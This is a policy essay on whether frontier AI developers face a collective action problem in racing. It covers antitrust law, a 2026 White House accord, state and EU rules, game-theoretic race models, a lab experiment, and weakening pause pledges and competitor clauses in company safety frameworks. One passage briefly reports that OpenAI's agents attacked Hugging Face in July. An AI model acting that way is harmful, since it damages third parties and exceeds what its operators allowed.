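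An agreement among rivals to slow down can be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If an agreement between competitors does nothing more than fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, courts normally condemn it without examining its effects in detail. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

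Felstead suggests that AI developers could test one another's models, report accidents and near misses, exchange safety methods, share computing power for safety work and develop technical standards together. Some of this already happens. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have a voluntary arrangement for sharing information. Such cooperation is relatively easy to defend if the companies keep prices and product plans out of it.

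Felstead also lists an agreement to pause development if a model crosses a safety threshold. This is legally riskier because companies that agree to train or release fewer models may be agreeing to limit output. Good motives might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and said that people who think competition is bad for a particular industry should take that argument to Congress. Developers who say that competition drives down safety standards are making a similar argument.

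A developer can still pause on its own, even if it hopes others will follow. Competitors can also lobby together for a law that would slow all of them, because US courts generally protect joint appeals to government. The legal status of conditional promises to pause is less clear, because a court might treat them as an agreement among competitors.

Companies that want to agree on a slowdown would therefore be wise to get government approval first. The Justice Department can tell them in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but private parties could still sue. Congress could exempt such agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act may also help, since it lets the president sponsor certain voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, but it is uncertain whether the Act could cover a slowdown in AI development.

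Official guidance would help with the easier cases too. US antitrust agencies had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024, and Anthropic asked regulators that year to explain what safety coordination the law permits. Felstead points out that the possibility of a lawsuit may deter companies even from legal cooperation. Amodei may have had this partly in mind when he called some forms of coordination "legally challenging".

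### The Accord and the laws in force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each is supposed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check its controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

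Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It also lacks most of what a common minimum would need. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. Two companies could each set up all four layers of oversight and still accept very different levels of risk. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and according to the text, its measures could later become law. The Accord may therefore matter more as a basis for later rules than as a constraint.

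Laws already in force go further, mostly by requiring disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply to American companies that offer such models in the EU, and Felstead describes them as raising minimum standards in a coordinated way. They come closest to a common minimum, but developers can show compliance through a code of practice that gives them considerable room to define how much risk is acceptable.

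California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. This makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company writes them and can revise them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than a leading developer could earn by releasing a model early. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois measure that Anthropic supported is also about transparency. These state measures move toward a common minimum for what developers must tell the public or regulators, but they set no common limit on how dangerous a model may be.

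The US government has restricted individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions were binding, but each applied to only one company's models. While Anthropic's models were unavailable, its customers could turn to a rival, just as they could have during a voluntary pause. Case-by-case action can stop a dangerous release and still leave careful developers at a competitive disadvantage.

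### Would the leading companies write the rules for themselves?

Dave Karpf, who has long analysed manifestos by technology executives, thinks the companies asking for rules should have little say in writing them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, and he believes Amodei is sincere. But he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. His summary of the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

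Karpf's most specific criticism is of the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that banks obey because they fear heavy penalties. He also asks who will pay AI evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company. If investors in the company pay them well, they are not independent. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

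Karpf was writing in September about a voluntary commitment, but his banking argument supports a mandatory one. The November principles meet part of that argument, since government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and regulators could block them. The law could also address part of the pay problem. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, charges them fees and employs the examiners itself, so a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner. An AI regulator could do the same, although it would still struggle to match the industry's salaries.

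METR's work at Anthropic gives mixed evidence. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. Yet Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, says METR reported that Anthropic's progress in capabilities had nearly doubled in a year, an awkward finding for a company calling for a slowdown. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from the public for commercial reasons, so outsiders could not fully check the finding.

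A strict law might also protect the leading companies from competition. Amodei would exempt smaller developers, which helps start-ups until they approach the frontier and face the full cost of compliance. Legislators could reduce that cost by providing free government testing. They could also rely on stronger enforcement of existing law and hold companies liable for harm, an approach Karpf takes from Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission. The leading companies would have less chance to shape rules that already exist. But liability works best when someone survives to sue and the company can afford to pay, so it suits ordinary harms better than catastrophes. Amodei wants both a safety law and liability, and says that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

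### Lobbying against audits

The companies' conduct when legislators take up their ideas is another reason for suspicion. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, accuses technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

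A company could sincerely prefer one national rule to many different state rules. That would explain why it opposes conflicting audit requirements, but it is a poor reason to oppose audits in general. A state law can apply to every developer that does business in the state, so it need not put one company at a disadvantage to its main rivals. If the national rule does not exist yet, defeating the state law leaves developers with no audit requirement.

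Anthropic faces a similar charge. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says the company lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever it writes in its essays. According to Diario TI, a draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden state laws. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company may have changed its mind, or the essay may describe an ideal that its lobbyists will trade away. It will be easier to tell when Congress has a specific bill to vote on.

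This objection weakens the companies' claim to be trusted advocates of regulation, but not the case for regulation itself. If developers resist audits because they expect them to be burdensome, legislators have reason to think the audits would change how developers behave.

### Developers in China

US law would not bind Chinese companies in China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this objection in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter.

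A rule can reduce risk without covering everyone. Suppose Chinese developers have a tenth of the market at a risk level of 0.8, on the scale of the earlier example, and American developers have the rest at 0.5. Total risk is 0.53. If a law brings the American developers down to 0.2, the total falls to 0.26. Chinese developers would then have to take 55 percent of the market before the total returned to 0.53. The law could also cover Chinese models sold in the United States.

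Bessent is mainly concerned about national power, which this arithmetic leaves out. For that concern, the size of the American lead matters. Diario TI reports Amodei's view that US developers are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If each day of waiting set US developers back a full day, two successive 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead. They would probably lose less than that, because they could keep using their older models for research and the new one for safety work. Still, a rule that is acceptable with a 12-month lead might look reckless with a three-month one.

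Amodei replies, as thezvi summarises it, that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China. The main one is to restrict access to advanced chips. Diario TI notes that new US rules on remote access to chips had already led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia. In Amodei's plan, export controls are supposed to preserve the time that domestic safety rules use up. If the controls fail, the objection becomes much stronger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closing the gap by July.

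The United States could also seek an agreement with China, which is Amodei's third step. In his November essay he welcomed the White House's plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents. Each side could use it to warn the other of an accident, but it would not limit what either side builds. Any agreement on pace would require inspecting training runs that both governments may want to keep secret, and Amodei acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify.

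## Whether developers face a collective action problem at all

An agreement to slow down works only among developers that would rather slow down together than keep racing. Inspectors can show two rivals that each is complying, but this helps only if both have that preference. A law can bind even developers that would rather race.

Askell and colleagues count a situation as a collective action problem only if every party would be better off if all cooperated. If one important developer prefers the race to cooperation, the developers as a group do not have a collective action problem by this definition, however bad the race is for everyone else.

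### How Anthropic and Karnofsky can both be right

Anthropic says a collective action problem drove its February 2026 policy change, but Karnofsky does not regard the race as a coordination problem. He strongly doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes the race, because he thinks some companies close behind the frontier would welcome a rival's pause.

Karnofsky's claim is about what the rivals want, while Anthropic's is about total risk. No developer can bring that risk down alone, because it depends on what several of them do. This is true even if some of them enjoy the race.

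Suppose developers A and B would each gain 4 if all three developers slowed down, while C, which is behind and hopes to overtake them, would lose 1. A and B have a collective action problem with each other, but the three together do not, since C would refuse even if it fully trusted the others. Inspection might be enough to get A and B to cooperate, but C would slow down only if it were legally required or paid to. Askell and colleagues point out that bargaining can help when cooperation creates more value in total but leaves one party worse off. If A and B each paid C 1, all three would gain from slowing down.

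Karnofsky would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative. He also says that if every relevant company approached the matter as Anthropic does, promises to match competitors' safety would do a lot to prevent a race to the bottom. His disagreement with Anthropic's official account is therefore mostly about the other companies, as he saw them in February.

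### A race that teams win by cutting safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who share an interest in safety but compete anyway. *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

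The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At μ = 2, the gap in skill between the best and worst possible teams matters twice as much as dropping every precaution.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

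Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

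The formulas depend on how much the teams know. In the table, *x* is a team's own capability, *k* is *en* − *e* + 1, and Δ is the leader's capability minus the second team's. No safety level goes above 1.

| What teams know | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*) if μ < *en*, otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | *x*/*k* | 1 − *n*μ/((*n*+1)*k*) if μ < *k*, otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n*+1)μⁿ) |
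| Everyone's | Δ/*e* for the leader | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n*+1)) if μ < *e*, otherwise this plus (μ−*e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n*+1)μⁿ) |

The last row depends on the second team, which can overtake the leader only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. That is not worth the extra danger as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*, so a leader with a narrow margin takes large risks to stay ahead.

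With five teams, μ = 2 and full enmity, teams that know nothing choose a safety level of 2/5, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The next table gives results for other cases with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No knowledge | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

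In this model, fewer teams and less enmity generally make the race much safer, and knowledge of teams' capabilities generally makes it more dangerous. But knowledge can sometimes reduce the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56 percent if teams know only their own capability and 42 percent if they know everyone's. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is rarely weak. At μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

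The teams in this model face a collective action problem because of how the model is set up. With five teams at full enmity, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, and the winner's AI works 40 percent of the time, so each team's expected payoff is 0.08. If all five chose complete safety, each would expect 0.2. They would lose nothing by slowing down together, because nobody in the model benefits from getting AI sooner. Real developers and their customers do benefit from getting it sooner, so the model cannot show whether real developers would want to slow down together.

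The result about knowledge seems to count against embedded evaluators and other kinds of transparency, but Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In a version of their model where a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, joint restraint is harder to sustain the longer they stay hidden, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Firms in their model watch each other and adjust continuously, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose a safety level once. Frontier developers release one model after another, so their situation seems closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. Evaluators could also report whether a company is keeping its precautions, which is different from revealing who is ahead.

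In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams without enmity toward each other choose complete safety if they know either no team's capability or every team's. The argument for staying in the market adds a motive for cutting corners that doesn't depend on enmity. If a developer thinks its own AI would work with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.6, it has a reason to try to win, even if it would be equally happy with either developer's success. If the rival believes the reverse, both have a reason to cut corners.

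### When rushing is the losing move

Katja Grace, who had surveyed more than 550 AI researchers about the future of their field, argued in Time in 2023 that AI is not a classic arms race. In a classic arms race, two sides spend heavily on weapons and neither gains an advantage, but a side that stopped would lose the war. Grace argued that an AI race is different because the AI itself may win, in which case rushing can be the losing move.

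She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone can get there by stepping carefully. One person realises that sprinting might break the ice, but thinks he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway. His reasoning resembles the argument for staying in the AI market with weaker constraints.

An example with invented payoffs shows when she is right. Two developers compete for a first prize of 10 and a second prize of 4, and both get nothing if the ice breaks. If both are careful, the ice holds and each is equally likely to come first, so each expects 7. If only one sprints, it is sure to come first as long as the ice holds.

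| Ice holds if one sprints / if both do | Both careful | Sprint alone | Both sprint | Careful while the other sprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 80% | 7 | 9 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 60% / 50% | 7 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 60% / 30% | 7 | 6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

When the ice is thick, each developer does better by sprinting whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When it is thinner, each does best by copying the other, as in the assurance game. In the bottom row, each does better by being careful whatever the other does, so two developers who understood their position would have no collective action problem, and sprinting would be a mistake.

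*Against racing to AGI* makes a similar argument. It presents the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes the payoffs on the grounds that racing probably has smaller gains and larger risks than its supporters think.

However, a larger danger does not always produce restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and finds a "suicide region" where players race even though they expect the outcome to be bad for them. If the second prize in the bottom row is 0 instead of 4, each developer gets 5 when both are careful and 6 when it sprints alone. If the other developer sprints, sprinting is worth 1.5 and being careful is worth 0. Sprinting is therefore the better choice in either case, so both developers sprint and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

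Grace's argument therefore holds only if coming second is clearly better than a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption* suggests improving second place through windfall clauses, which require the winner to share its gains, and finds that well-designed private liability would also discourage unsafe deployment. So far, second place has been quite comfortable for American AI companies. A government that fears domination by a rival power may see it very differently, so the argument is probably stronger for competition between OpenAI and Anthropic than for competition between the US and Chinese governments.

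Developers also act on their own estimate of the risk. One that believes the chance of avoiding disaster is 90 percent will race ahead even if the true chance is 60 percent. Grace worries that talk of an arms race encourages researchers and investors who are chasing fame and fortune, when for most people it may not matter much whether Meta beats Microsoft.

### Five conditions that make cooperation likelier

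In Askell and colleagues' account, a company cooperates if it expects to do better that way, given how likely it thinks the others are to do the same. If *p* is that probability, it cooperates when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

where *a* is its payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it alone defects, and *d* when both defect. Cooperation is therefore more likely if trust (*p*) is high, if companies gain a lot from cooperating together (*a*) and lose little by cooperating alone (*b*), and if they gain little from exploiting others (*c*) and would suffer if everyone defected (*d*).

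In the assurance game described earlier, a developer needed to be more than two thirds sure that its rival would cooperate. Changing any one of the four payoffs by a single point in favor of cooperation lowers that threshold to one half. Small changes in the payoffs can therefore substantially reduce the trust that cooperation requires.

Trust among frontier developers is hard to judge. The July statement should have raised trust, because it showed that senior people at several companies want the world to be able to slow down. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise probably lowered it. According to Askell and colleagues, trust can reinforce itself, whether it is rising or falling, since a company that shows more trust tends to receive more in return. Karnofsky says that Anthropic finds it very hard to know what safeguards its competitors have, or even what their models can do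 while still in training or internal use. Embedded evaluators can provide this information if companies let them report what they find.

The shared gain from slowing down depends on what developers would do with the time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety makes joint restraint easier to sustain, but racing is still an equilibrium if the danger is low enough, even when safety advances almost as fast as firms can advance.

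How much a company loses by holding back alone depends largely on how long it holds back. Anthropic has been willing to delay training by six weeks without waiting for its rivals, and it loses even less from its 14-day trial wait. A company would lose much more by pausing for several years. Developers could therefore start with short waits and lengthen them as others joined, so that none of them ever had much to lose if a rival cheated.

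The temptation to exploit a rival's restraint looks like the least favourable of the five conditions. Askell and colleagues say that close competitors make cooperation harder, and the leading American companies are often only months apart. They also warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game that companies play only once. In a repeated game, a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later, but they might never get the chance if it could use a new model to speed up its own research and pull far ahead. Amodei's proposed speed limit is meant to prevent this.

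Developers probably expect to lose more from a race in which nobody holds back than they did before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss will still be smaller than society's. Askell and colleagues note that this limit may lead companies to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. They usually assume, as a kind of worst case, that companies seek only profit. They say they do not believe this, and add that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can help make it true.

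### An experiment with paid players

Models like these assume that players calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each player represented a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, for an expected length of nine rounds. Whoever had gone further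 won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

A winner who had played Unsafe risked losing all earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. In a tie, both players faced this risk.

Two players who always played Safe could expect 59 points each, while two who always played Unsafe could expect 61 each in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. The 10 percent group therefore had no collective action problem, since both players did better by both playing Unsafe. In the other two groups, a player choosing only between always Safe and always Unsafe did best by matching the opponent, as in the assurance game.

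From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent risk group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more safety at 90 percent than at 60, but the difference was only about 0.03 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance, even though the expected reward for racing together was about three quarters lower at 90 percent. This is a reason to doubt that greater danger is enough to make competitors careful. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices either.

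Players seemed to respond to each other. In an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In their planned statistical model, which allows each pair its own general tendency toward Unsafe play, the figure was about 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

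The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from a habit of taking risks.

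No laboratory game of this kind could reproduce the dangers that worry AI developers. In the game, a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, or both players in a tie, whereas in Grace's ice analogy everyone falls in. The players were strangers competing for a few pounds, with no regulators, reputations or staff to consider and no way to negotiate. Fernández Domingos and Han also set the payoffs themselves, so their results cannot show whether real developers would prefer to slow down together.

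### Do developers want slower progress?

Fudenberg and Koh model when two profit-seeking firms prefer joint restraint. A firm's profits grow with its own speed at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so when both race at full speed, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both instead move only as fast as safety knowledge advances, a fraction *g* of full speed, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no risk of disaster. The firms earn more at this slower speed exactly when the effective yearly rate of disaster from racing is above (1 − *g*)(α − β).

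Suppose two firms would each raise their profits by 10 percent a year if both raced, and safety work advances at half the speed of development in a race. Slowing development to match safety work then reduces profit growth by 5 percentage points, so the firms should prefer to slow down if racing brings a disaster rate above 5 percent a year. An executive who thinks the rate is 1 percent would want to race even if a treaty held every rival back.

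One sceptic in an online debate thought developers were racing and accepted that a small lead can separate enormous profits from bankruptcy, but doubted that the best pace for society was much slower than the actual one. Developers bear a large share of AI's risks and benefits, which gives them a reason to avoid recklessness. Export controls and tariffs already slow progress, and the politicians who impose them get the credit but share the cost with everyone else.

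The sceptic argued that companies that really preferred collective restraint would lobby for measures to slow everyone, while moving as fast as they could in the meantime. The sceptic knew of no such lobbying and took this as a sign that the companies did not want much slower progress.

Another participant replied that a company counts only the risk it adds beyond its competitors' and gains a great deal by being ahead. This person thought that leaders who expect to build extremely powerful AI would like a year or two for safety testing as they approach it, if competition allowed. Few would want an indefinite ban, because they think the benefits outweigh the risks. On this view, the test should be whether companies ask for delay, and the lack of calls for a ban is only weak evidence about whether they face a collective action problem.

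The companies' calls for common rules in 2026 largely meet that test. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support for Amodei's September proposal to slow down. Anthropic meanwhile kept speeding up its development. Calling for a slowdown while speeding up is close to what the sceptic said a company trapped in a race would do, though critics call it hypocrisy.

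The test is not strict, though. A company can easily ask for rules while lobbying against specific ones, as Bores accuses OpenAI of doing. A leading company might also want a slower pace because it preserves its lead, whatever it thinks about safety. The earlier silence was also weak evidence for the sceptic's view, since a company that wanted restraint but thought it politically impossible had little reason to lobby for it.

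A company's support for a specific bill that would delay its own next model would be more convincing, especially if the company is behind. Anthropic's training delay shows what the company will do alone, but not whether its rivals would accept the same limits.

The sceptic may also have been right at first and wrong later. In the example above, an executive who raises their estimate of the yearly rate of disaster from 1 percent to 6 percent switches from preferring the race to preferring restraint. The events of 2026 could have changed some estimates by that much. Karnofsky made his judgement in February, before any of these statements, and said then that the situation could change. He declined to name the companies he had in mind, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them has since asked for a slower pace.

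## Whether safety commitments have in fact weakened toward the lowest

Frontier developers have published and revised safety policies since 2023, so readers can check whether these companies are weakening their commitments as A and B do in the worked example. The evidence is less direct because no real company publishes a single number for its risk.

If developers were converging on the least careful of them, they would drop absolute standards, such as promises to pause regardless of what rivals do. More of them would adopt competitor clauses, and the safeguards protecting their models would weaken. These changes need not happen together. A company can drop a promise it was never going to keep without making any model more dangerous, or keep a strict policy while letting its filters get worse. Only weaker safeguards directly raise today's risk. The other two changes affect what a company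 is likely to do later, under pressure.

A slide toward the lowest also requires the most careful companies to move toward the least careful ones. If every company became less careful by the same amount, that would be bad too, but it would not be a slide toward the lowest.

### Promises to pause

The broadest evidence comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

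Five of the nine companies had published safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. According to the institute, all of these except xAI have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally when they approach a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on competitors. The other four companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, had no framework.

Four out of five is a high proportion, but it only counts companies, and the finding gives no dates for the changes. A single reviewer made the specific criticisms of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Reviewers with those concerns may be quicker than others to call a revision a retreat.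 This possible bias hardly matters for Anthropic, because the company itself says it no longer makes the old commitment.

OpenAI's case is less clear. The institute's summary of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still lists halting development among the measures for a model at the top tier. The reviewer objects that OpenAI can now adjust its requirements in response to a rival, which makes the promise conditional but doesn't remove it.

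A company's promise can also remain in place but have little effect. Mistral signed the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, under which a company should not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below set thresholds. But Mistral has published no framework defining its thresholds. It would rank ahead of Anthropic in a simple count of promises to stop, yet the reviewers gave Mistral's safety framework an F and Anthropic's a B-.

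The institute's overall grades are a rough guide to the direction of change. Since the previous edition in winter 2025, Anthropic has stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C, while OpenAI has slipped from C+ to C. Meta has risen from D to D+, Z.ai has gone from D to D-, and xAI and DeepSeek have fallen from D to F. Most of the decline was at the bottom, and the gap between the best and the worst grew. The grades cover much more than constraints, including lawsuits and whistleblower protection, and the institute added two indicators and one reviewer between editions. Still, they do not suggest that the more careful companies are falling to the level of the least careful. The decline at the bottom could matter later, because a developer that judges itself against its worst rivals now has more room to weaken its constraints.

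#### What changed in Anthropic's standard

Williams and Freund, whose views are their own and not GovAI's, have analyzed Anthropic's change most closely. They say the old policy started from a high level of safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors were not adopting similar ones. The new policy starts from a lower level, and Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

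The two approaches might produce the same safeguards if every company knew exactly what its rivals were doing. Companies are usually unsure, though, because their rivals keep many safeguards confidential. Under the old policy, a company that was unsure about its rivals kept the strong safeguard, whereas under the new one it leaves that safeguard out.

Anthropic also now specifies safeguards only one capability level ahead, rather than two. It removed the threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, along with the associated requirement to make a written case about the risk. The remaining threshold for automated research is roughly the higher of the previous two.

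Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to view it more favourably. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking that promise would have drawn far more scrutiny than publishing a report that admits the danger. They worry about this less than some other critics do, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. That is reasonable, but it makes the loss smaller only by assuming that the original promise was worth little.

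### The competitor clauses compared

METR's 2023 model clause was meant to be embarrassing to use, because a developer had to admit that its scaling (building ever more capable models) was no longer safe. The developer could use the clause only if it thought the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The table compares this clause with the two most detailed clauses that companies later adopted.

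| | METR's model clause, 2023 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Unacceptable risk from rivals, after the developer has exhausted other ways to prevent it | A rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals |
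| Who decides | The developer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the comparison plays a major role |
| What the developer must disclose | To staff, board and state authorities: that it is using the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe | To the public: that it has adjusted its safeguards, with reasons for thinking they are still stronger than the rival's | How its models and safeguards compare with rivals', how this affected the decision, any benefits of going on, and its efforts to warn the public and seek regulation |
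| What minimum remains | No fixed safeguard, but the developer keeps testing and keeps pressing for limits on everyone, itself included | Overall risk of severe harm must not rise, and safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's | Current protections against chemical and biological misuse |

The later clauses are easier to use than METR's. METR treated the exception as a last resort, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to exhaust its alternatives first. OpenAI must announce an adjustment but need not call its own work unsafe. Anthropic comes closer to METR on this point because it promises to acknowledge significant risk in absolute terms, though it can do so in a routine report published every three to six months.

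However, the minimums have become firmer. METR's clause did not require a developer to keep any safeguard. OpenAI's minimum depends partly on the rival's safeguards and falls if they weaken, but the condition on overall risk limits how far. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also describes that condition as a requirement for any adjustment. Anthropic's minimum covers only chemical and biological weapons, but it does not depend on rivals.

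Exceptions in Anthropic's own safety policy have become routine. Williams and Freund recount that the 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version, in October 2024, added the broader exception described earlier, which required only that a rival have weaker safeguards. By 2026, risk reports had a standard heading for comparison with rivals, to be used whenever Anthropic relies on such a comparison.

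#### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought all the developers now follow the principle that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices." The institute's own comparison of the frameworks only partly supports this. It describes OpenAI and Anthropic comparing themselves with rivals when they choose and adjust safeguards, but describes no such practice at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Google DeepMind has used relative reasoning elsewhere, as described earlier, but Williams and colleagues' count of at least six of thirteen organisations is a safer estimate than "all".

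A framework without a competitor clause is not necessarily stricter. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, the company releases a model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. This looks like an absolute standard, but the framework does not specify who decides, and the company could start accepting more risk without invoking any exception.

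Meta's April 2026 framework is clearer about who decides. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The reviewers complained that the board has no power over releases and that some thresholds are undisclosed.

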